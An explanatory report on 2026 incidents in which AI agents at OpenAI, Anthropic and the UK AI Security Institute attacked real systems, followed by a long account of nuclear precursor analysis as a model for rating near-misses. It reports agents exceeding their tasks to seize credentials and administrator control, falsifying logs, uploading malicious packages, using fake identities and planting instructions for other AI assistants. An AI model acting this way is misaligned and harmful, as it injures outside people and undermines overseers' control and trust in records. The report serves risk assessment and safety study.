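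OpenAI's first statement called the main model "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was a research prototype never meant for the public. That correction implies less danger to customers, but it doesn't change the danger from internal use. OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment, strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes and locked the research model away. But on July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator control. That model is related to Astra, OpenAI's next public model. Locking away one model therefore does not settle whether this could happen again, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also reported escapes.

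### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

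OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the evidence came from July 7 onward. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the test's role. Some questions that matter greatly for risk were out of scope, including whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how far the security breach extended. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings.

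Their evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

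The investigation found a wider range of apparent motives than OpenAI's first statement suggested, which had described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. This is more worrying than an attempt to steal one answer, which can end once the answer is found, because an agent that collects access in case it proves useful has no obvious point at which to stop. The percentages are rough because the investigators had little time to check the sorting.

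The two August reports also appear to conflict over the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of an action or its result. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither report establishes this. If the agents could falsify what the monitors read, OpenAI's confidence in its new monitoring needs to be re-examined.

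Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely showed any intent to deceive people. All the faked entries they found were small, obvious tests. These findings make the tampering less alarming, but they depend on a review done mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively described a malicious code change as harmless. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

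### When records are incomplete or altered

The investigators began with a much smaller set of transcripts, about 285 by the end of their first visit. To check its coverage, they picked random messages from the board and searched the set for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, and after a larger check the company estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and traced another six to agents in the set.

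The investigators learned from the extra transcripts that agents had successfully faked entries. This was one of the most important facts in the case, and they found it only on their third visit. Any assessor can use the same check if they have a second record, such as the message board, that was not used to select the first.

An assessor who knows the coverage can state a range. Suppose that 1% of the recorded activity consists of attempts to reach model weights, an invented figure. If the records cover a share *c* of all activity, the true percentage lies between

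*c* × 1% and *c* × 1% + (1 − *c*) × 100%.

The lower end is the rate if none of the missing activity consists of such attempts, and the upper end is the rate if all of it does. With 90% coverage, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. With 30% coverage, it is 0.3% to 70.3%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Coverage is itself an estimate, and finding 93 of 100 messages is compatible with true coverage of about 86% to 97%.

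The assessor can treat altered records as missing. If the assessor sets aside the 7% of transcripts with faked entries, and those transcripts contain an average share of the activity, trusted coverage falls from 90% to about 84%. The range widens to between 0.8% and 17.1%.

The upper end of such a range is usually far too high, but an assessor should have a reason for lowering it. Activity lost to random crashes probably resembles the activity that was recorded, but gaps that an agent might have caused deserve more suspicion. In this case, some records were lost when sandboxes reset, and agents had discussed triggering resets to erase evidence. The investigators found no sign that any agent succeeded in doing so, which is a reason to lower the upper end but not to ignore it.

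Another organization's records can narrow the range further. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and said it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The agents would have had to falsify evidence held by both companies to hide the connection.

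The assessor should then ask which missing fact would change the estimate most. One way is to calculate the estimate twice for each unknown, once with the best plausible answer and once with the worst. To use invented numbers, suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe would be 5 in a million if the stolen secrets gave no access to model weights and 80 in a million if they did. Suppose it would be 10 or 14 in a million depending on why so many agents stopped on July 12. The assessor should ask about the secrets first and report a range of 5 to 80 in a million until someone answers.

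In the real case, too, it is probably most important to find out what happened with those secrets, and more generally what happened from July 13 to 19. The agents gained their greatest control over OpenAI's systems that week, and almost none of it falls within the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. The records were also most exposed to tampering then. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they did, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

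## Testing the model again after the event

Even a complete record shows only what a model did once, under one set of conditions. An assessor also needs to know what the model could have done (its capability) and how readily it would act this way again under other conditions (its propensity). Investigators can estimate both by testing the model again, as they did after several of the 2026 incidents.

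A single event sets only a lower limit on capability. Agents that take over one company's server can take over similar servers, but they may have stopped because they ran out of time or had already reached their goal. A single event provides even less evidence about propensity, because a model that breaks the rules once may do so in half its runs or in one in ten thousand.

The original event can also make a model look more restrained than it usually is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model was attacking strangers' computers when it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to 10 more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its restraint in the original run seems to have been partly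 luck.

### The UK incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In 122 runs across seven models, each agent had to find a protected piece of data. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. No agent broke out of its sandbox, because the agents already had internet access.

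In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet that were aimed at real people and organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and obey them. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it and that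 preventing it depended on human vigilance.

An error in the task partly explains the misbehavior. Some agents were wrongly told that the network they needed for the intended solution was off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of 10 runs with this error. But in some runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

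### How to read 10 runs in 122

Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If UK AISI had repeated the exercise, chance alone would probably have produced a different count, so an assessor should give a range. Wilson's formula for a confidence interval works well when counts are small. With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.0947 ± 0.0496,

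or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that every run had the same chance of misbehavior and that no run influenced another. Neither assumption holds here, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the 10 runs were therefore partly consequences of an earlier one. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent runs (a number chosen for illustration), the range would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

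The rate of misbehavior also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs (range 11% to 35%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (range 0.5% to 15%). The other five models together had a rate of zero, with an upper limit of 8%. The overall 8.2% is an average that doesn't describe any particular model, and it would have been higher if UK AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs.

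Even a perfect interval would apply only to more runs of the same kind. Members of the public use models with the filters on, and hardly any of them ask a model to break into a network, let alone with faulty instructions. The filters can make a large difference. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three of its own incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

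The number of runs also differs between the test and deployment. If, to use another invented figure, a session of ordinary use were a thousand times less likely to go wrong than one of UK AISI's runs, a million sessions would still produce about 82 such events. To work out the rate in deployment from the test, an assessor needs a separate estimate of how much deployment's safeguards and tasks reduce it, and more runs of the original test would not provide that.

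### Replaying the attack

UK AISI published a follow-up on October 23, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). The researchers restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code and changed the information it had.

The researchers replayed the incident with edited versions of the model's notes. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The summary from the incident misleadingly used words such as "persona" for real people, so the researchers first made it neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.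 They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A second AI system without internet access made up realistic responses to the agent's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 4% to 30%.

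When the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 after about four clarifications and asked about the attack, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. If they let it carry on working, it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they called the attack harmful. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

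This result suggests that Mythos 5 cannot be relied on to stop a hacking task once it has good evidence that it is hurting a stranger, so an assessor should not count that barrier as protection against something worse. The model's answers to direct questions are also a poor guide to its behavior, so a developer cannot establish that a model is safe by asking it what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task shapes the conclusions. It often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be fake because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument they found, in any model, favored the view that the target was simulated. They suspect training rewarded such reasoning when it helped complete tasks, but they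 had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had already replayed the three incidents that Guru described to California legislators. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. In all four, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model spent many hours trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software, and it succeeded. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

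Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at important moments and changed a few lines of what they had seen.

| Model | Change | Share that went on without the change | Share that went on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
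| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 69% | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but acted as if it had permission, so a clear refusal of permission changed its behavior, but more evidence that the company was real did not. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Technical signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it described the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but did not change what it did. One line stating plainly that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its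 original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The scope reminder became much less effective within three turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions influence it more than an earlier instruction does. Developers should therefore not assume that a warning given at the start of a 30-hour task will still work near the end.

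Replays also led Anthropic to correct its account of the incidents. When the company disclosed the first three in July, it said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Guru said much the same in August. Researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% during the incident. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

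Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the worst of the nine about as serious as the PyPI case. In six of the other eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer that ran the evaluation.

Both organizations have also brought in METR. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, which they can extend, and access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. This scope is much wider than the one OpenAI set for Wijk and colleagues. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

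### Why a low rate may not mean a safe model

Replays start from a situation that one model had already created. To find out whether the behavior was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them from the start. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they checked its written reasoning to see why.

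| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
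| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in the way. A stronger version of GPT-5.5, or the same version given an easier target, might well attack. Measured propensity can therefore rise with capability even if a model's inclinations stay the same.

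Opus 4.8's result is probably too low for a different reason. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reasoned at such length that it used up all the text it could handle before the test ended. More generally, a test can miss a capability because the model lacked time, tools or good instructions. Someone who steals the model, or a careless colleague, may supply all of these later. A low score therefore shows only that these testers did not get better performance from the model, and an assessor should ask how hard they tried.

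Models also increasingly recognize tests, which can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, and the test will then overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may instead behave well, and the test will then understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often.

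Anthropic thinks better training probably explains some of the improvement since Mythos 5. It found that adding more alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developer intends, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. UK AISI does not rule that out, but says it cannot confidently credit training because the newer models are also better at recognizing tests. UK AISI's caution seems right for a risk estimate, since good behavior that depends on recognizing a test may not carry over to situations where the model could do real harm.

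A model calling a test fake is not enough reason for an assessor to dismiss its bad behavior there. Mythos 5 also called real people fake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI detected this kind of test awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing actual work. They recommend treating harmful acts in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

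The result also depends on the choice of test. In Anthropic's simulation of a hacking task with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed a severely harmful act about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In UK AISI's 100 challenges, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests counted different acts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide shows that neither figure is a fixed property of the model. An assessor with only one such test should not report its result as the model's overall propensity for harmful acts.

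A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The version in an incident may be unavailable, like the research model that OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face attack, and testing its successor doesn't show what the original would do. Anthropic gave newer models the transcripts of its old incidents and checked whether they would take the next harmful step. Opus 5 declined every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan, but almost never at the point where the internal research model had turned on its neighbors. A developer that announces it has replaced the model in an incident should therefore test the replacement in several situations, including some that differ from the incident.

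### Comparing a result with a capability threshold

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

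Nobody can directly measure whether a model has removed a bottleneck, so a developer has to choose substitute tests and a score that would indicate the model has crossed the threshold. It should set that score before seeing the results. It then runs the model with its filters off and the best available tools. Suppose the cut-off is 50 tasks out of 100 and the model solves 46. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 37% to 56%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The tests may also have understated the model's ability, which is a further reason to treat it as having crossed.

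If agents break into a defended company on their own, they have shown that they can do it, whatever they scored on earlier tests. Replays of an incident are less useful for showing what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's 32% in the UK AISI challenges measures how often it tried to attack. Another AI system invented the responses, so the figure does not show that the attacks would have worked on real defenses and cannot establish which hacking threshold Astra has reached.

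Crossing a threshold is evidence of risk because a more capable model can complete more of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. But capability evaluations do not measure risk itself, which also depends on how often the model or its users attempt an attack and on what could stop it. Suppose model A is above the hacking threshold and model B is below it. A succeeds in 40% of its attacks but attempts one in only one session per million, while B succeeds in 10% but attempts one in every 10,000 sessions. Over a million sessions, A carries out 0.4 successful attacks on average and B carries out 10, or 25 times as many.

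A threshold also reduces a gradual change to a yes or a no. A model that scores just above the threshold gets the same answer as a later model that scores far above it, even though the first is hardly more dangerous than a model just below the threshold. If the developer adds a filter that blocks most attacks, the risk goes down, but the model stays over the threshold because its underlying ability has not changed.

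## Precursor analysis: measuring how close an event came

How close an event came to catastrophe depends on what the model could do and which barriers were still in place. American nuclear regulators have used precursor analysis to estimate this for reactors since 1979. They take an event that harmed nobody and calculate the chance that it would have ended in an accident, given what had already failed.

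Precursor analysis is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. Meltdowns are too rare to study by counting alone. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core-damage accidents at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Pumps, valves and generators fail much more often, so engineers can measure how reliable each one is and work out how likely they are to fail together.

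### Three Mile Island and the start of the program

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The valve lowers the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but cooling water escapes if it fails to close. The core was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted.

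*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the idea of studying events like the one at Davis-Besse to a committee that reviewed the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. In 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyze such precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident. The program's first major report, released in 1982, covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

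The program measures the chance of core damage, or serious damage to the reactor's fuel from overheating. It does not measure the chance that radioactive material escapes or that people die. Core damage comes before most of the worst outcomes, and engineers can model it without predicting the weather or the speed of an evacuation. Wheatley and colleagues note that a large early release of radiation should be much less likely than core damage, for instance 10 times less likely.

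### How the NRC selects events

Plant operators must report certain failures and deviations to the NRC. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency sorts these reports. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, fully reviews about 100 to 200 of them a year and eliminates roughly 85%. The lab keeps a report if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else also went wrong, the plant lost its outside electricity supply, or a safety system could not do its job. Reviewers can also keep any event that they judge from experience could have led to core damage.

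An NRC analyst then examines the remaining reports. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event was minor. The analyst studies the other events in detail, using a computer model of the plant involved. A second analyst checks every case, including those judged not to be precursors.

Few candidate events qualify as precursors. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015), a critical account published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 17 precursors among 458 candidates in the 2013 fiscal year. Many precursors involve no visible incident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists 149 precursors over ten years. In 99 of them, equipment was faulty but nothing had happened that required it to work, and about a quarter of those faults had existed for at least ten years.

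### The two measures

An initiating event disturbs the plant and forces its safety systems to respond. Losing outside electricity is one example. For these events, the NRC calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that came with it).

A degraded condition is a fault in equipment that exists without an initiating event. A backup generator may be broken for months while the plant has no need of it. Here the NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability:

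ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP.

Both terms on the right cover the period when the equipment was faulty. CCDP is the chance of core damage with the fault, and CDP is the baseline, the chance if the same plant's equipment had been as reliable as usual. If a plant has an initiating event and faulty equipment at the same time, the NRC calculates both measures and reports the higher one.

An event is a precursor if its result is at least 10^-6, or 1 in a million. It is an important precursor if the result is at least 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* explains that results at this level generally exceed the chance of core damage that most plants face in a year. At 10^-3, or 1 in 1,000, the event is a significant precursor, and the NRC includes it in reports to Congress.

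The threshold for initiating events can be higher than 1 in a million. The NRC calculates the probability of core damage if the plant lost one of its normal means of removing heat and could not restore it, with all safety equipment working. If that probability exceeds 1 in a million, it becomes the threshold. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

Both measures describe the past. A ΔCDP of 1 in 1,000 means that the fault added that much risk before somebody repaired it. Neither measure covers what the event revealed about other plants with the same design or the same poor maintenance, so an assessor has to examine that separately.

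### A worked example

Under the central rule, the analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to whatever failed and leaves everything else at its ordinary chance of failing, including what worked and equipment that was never called on. If the analyst treated every success as certain, every event without core damage would score zero.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 shows why an analysis should not assume that a successful response was certain to succeed. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems. Lochbaum describes how workers prevented a meltdown by fetching cable from a warehouse and improvising power connections to other pumps. They had little time and no guarantee that the warehouse would have what they needed. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 40%.

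An event tree is a diagram that follows an event through each barrier, with a probability at every branch. In this invented example, a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, batteries keep the cooling system running for a few hours, and the crew has a 90% chance of restoring outside power before the batteries run out.

One night a storm cuts off the outside power. The first generator fails, the second starts, and the core stays cool. The analyst gives the power loss and the first generator's failure a probability of 1, which leaves three paths:

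| Second generator | Outside power back in time | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.98 |
| Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 |
| Fails | No | Core damage | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 |

The CCDP is 0.002, or 2 in 1,000, so this is a significant precursor. If both generators had started, the CCDP would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 4 in 100,000. The failure of the first generator therefore raised the CCDP by a factor of 50.

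Now suppose that the storm never came. A routine test shows that the first generator is broken and would not have started at any time in the past three months. There was a 1% chance of losing outside power during those months, so

CCDP = 0.01 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20 in a million

CDP = 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.4 in a million

ΔCDP = 20 − 0.4 = 19.6 in a million.

The same broken generator scores about 100 times higher in the storm than in the test. Maintenance was equally bad in both cases, and the only difference is that the plant needed the generator during the storm. A high score therefore shows that an accident was close, but not necessarily that the plant was worse run than one with a low score.

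The 90% chance of getting power back needs its own evidence. The NRC credits an additional rescue measure only if it existed at the time of the event, and looks for written procedures, trained staff and enough time to carry it out.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, Davis-Besse had a much more serious problem than the stuck valve of 1977. Inspectors found cracks in several nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant leaking from a crack in one nozzle had corroded a cavity in the lid around it. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining was left to hold in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. That crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

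The plant's operator found two more problems later that year. If a reactor leaks, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. At Davis-Besse, loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump. Any fibers that got through would probably have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

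The lining held, so there was no initiating event. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) therefore calculates a ΔCDP for the year before the discovery, when all three problems existed together. It uses these estimates:

| Size of leak | Ordinary chance per year | Chance in the year before discovery | Chance that the sump then fails | Chance that the pumps cannot cope with a failed sump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
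| Large | 5 in a million | 3% | 20% | 80% |
| Medium | 40 in a million | 1.5% | 3% | 50% |
| Small | 500 in a million | 17% | 0.3% | 40% |

The lid was badly damaged but had not failed, so the analysts had to estimate how likely it was to burst. Experts judged how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how long the flaw had existed. Researchers combined these judgments with possible rates of corrosion and cracking to simulate many versions of the year, then compared the damage in each version with the strength of the metal. They used the share of versions in which the lid burst as the probability of a leak.

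The sump estimates are also partly judgment. Older risk models used a 5 in 100,000 chance of sump failure for every kind of leak. Newer research suggested the chance was far higher and depended on the leak's size. For a large leak from the lid, the plausible range was 10% to 40%, and the analysts used the geometric mean, 20%. They assumed the high-pressure pumps would certainly fail when recirculating water after a small or medium leak, because tests had shown that even a little fiber would destroy them. They left the failure probabilities of other equipment unchanged.

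The most dangerous path was a large leak followed by a clogged sump. The 3% in the table is rounded from about 2.6%, so the chance of this path was

0.026 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.0042, or 4.2 in 1,000.

Adding the other paths gave a CCDP of 6.2 in 1,000. The CDP, the chance of core damage in an ordinary year, was 0.063 in 1,000. The difference, about 6 in 1,000, made Davis-Besse a significant precursor. As of July 2024, the NRC had not identified another significant precursor since.

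The three problems were much more dangerous together than apart. The damaged lid alone would have added about 600 in a million to the risk, the sump problem alone about 1 in a million, and the pump problem alone about 3 in a million. Assessing each problem separately and adding the results would have given about 604 in a million, a tenth of the combined figure.

The analysts could not calculate a proper margin of error, so they changed one set of assumptions at a time. The results ranged from 3 to 30 in 1,000 when they changed the assumptions about leaks, 5 to 9 in 1,000 for the pumps, and 2 to 40 in 1,000 for the sump, although the NRC considers the cases at the top of the sump range unrealistic. All of these results are above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the classification is much more certain than the exact estimate.

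These ranges still leave out some important uncertainties. The analysts did not test how the result would change if they had asked other experts or if the inspection had happened on another date. The date matters because the cavity was growing. The result covers the year before its discovery, and another year of operation would have been more dangerous.

### Two scales that do not need failure rates

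Nuclear regulators also use a simpler scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which does not require a probability for every barrier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages it. According to the NRC, the scale runs from level 0, for events with no safety significance, through incidents at levels 1 to 3, to accidents at levels 4 to 7. It now covers any event involving radiation, including events during transport (IAEA, 2009).

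The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* bases some ratings on actual harm. It places a 1987 accident with a radioactive source in Goiânia, Brazil, which killed four people, at level 5. An event without harm can still get a rating for its effect on the plant's safety layers, which all have to fail before serious harm can occur. Under the manual (IAEA, 2001), raters identify the worst potential consequences, set a basic rating according to how effective the safety provisions were, and then consider additional factors.

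Aviation regulators in the European Union use a similar approach, the European Risk Classification Scheme. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), an assessor determines how severe the potential accident would have been and uses a barrier model to determine how probable it was, based on which barriers existed and how effective they were. A matrix then combines severity and probability into a score.

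The table applies the reasoning behind each scale to a separate invented event. In the first, a plant sterilizes medical equipment with a powerful radioactive source, and a faulty lock lets a worker open the door while the source is exposed. An alarm sounds and the worker stays out. In the second, an air traffic controller puts two airliners on a collision course, and the pilots turn away after a cockpit warning.

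| | Sterilization plant, nuclear scale | Two airliners, aviation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | One worker dies of radiation | Hundreds die in a collision |
| Barrier that failed | The door lock | The controller |
| Barrier that stopped the event | The alarm | The cockpit warning |
| Barrier still in reserve | The worker's handheld radiation meter | The pilots' own eyesight |
| Relative rating | Fairly low, because two sound layers remained | High, because the outcome is extreme and the last barrier is weak |

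The official tables would turn these assessments into a level or a score. If the alarm at the sterilization plant had also been broken, the event would have received a higher rating, even if the worker had still been unhurt.

These scales are quick to use and prompt raters to ask the right questions. But a rating only ranks events, so raters can't use it to calculate how far an event raised risk above a baseline. Counting layers can also mislead, because a steel door and a tired guard are not equally reliable. Wheatley and colleagues converted INES ratings into rough probabilities of core damage to compare countries outside the United States, but they describe the results as very imprecise.

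### Objections and replies

A precursor analysis can include only the accident paths in its model. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010, and add that nobody can prove a list of paths is complete. Sattison reports that in 1990 analysts found 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information.

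An event that doesn't fit the model can show where the model needs work. Sattison makes this one of the purposes of a precursor program, and by 1997 the number of events set aside had fallen to zero. This can improve the model over time, but it doesn't help with the event at hand. A path missing from the model adds nothing to the total, so the estimate will usually be too low. An assessor who can't place an event in the model should report it as unscored, because a low score would be misleading.

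Failures may also depend on one another. In the invented storm, the second generator had a 2% chance of failing. If dirty fuel stopped the first generator and both shared a tank, that chance might be 30%, and the CCDP would rise from 2 to 30 in 1,000. Similarly, Davis-Besse's two supposedly independent emergency cooling systems drew water from the same sump.

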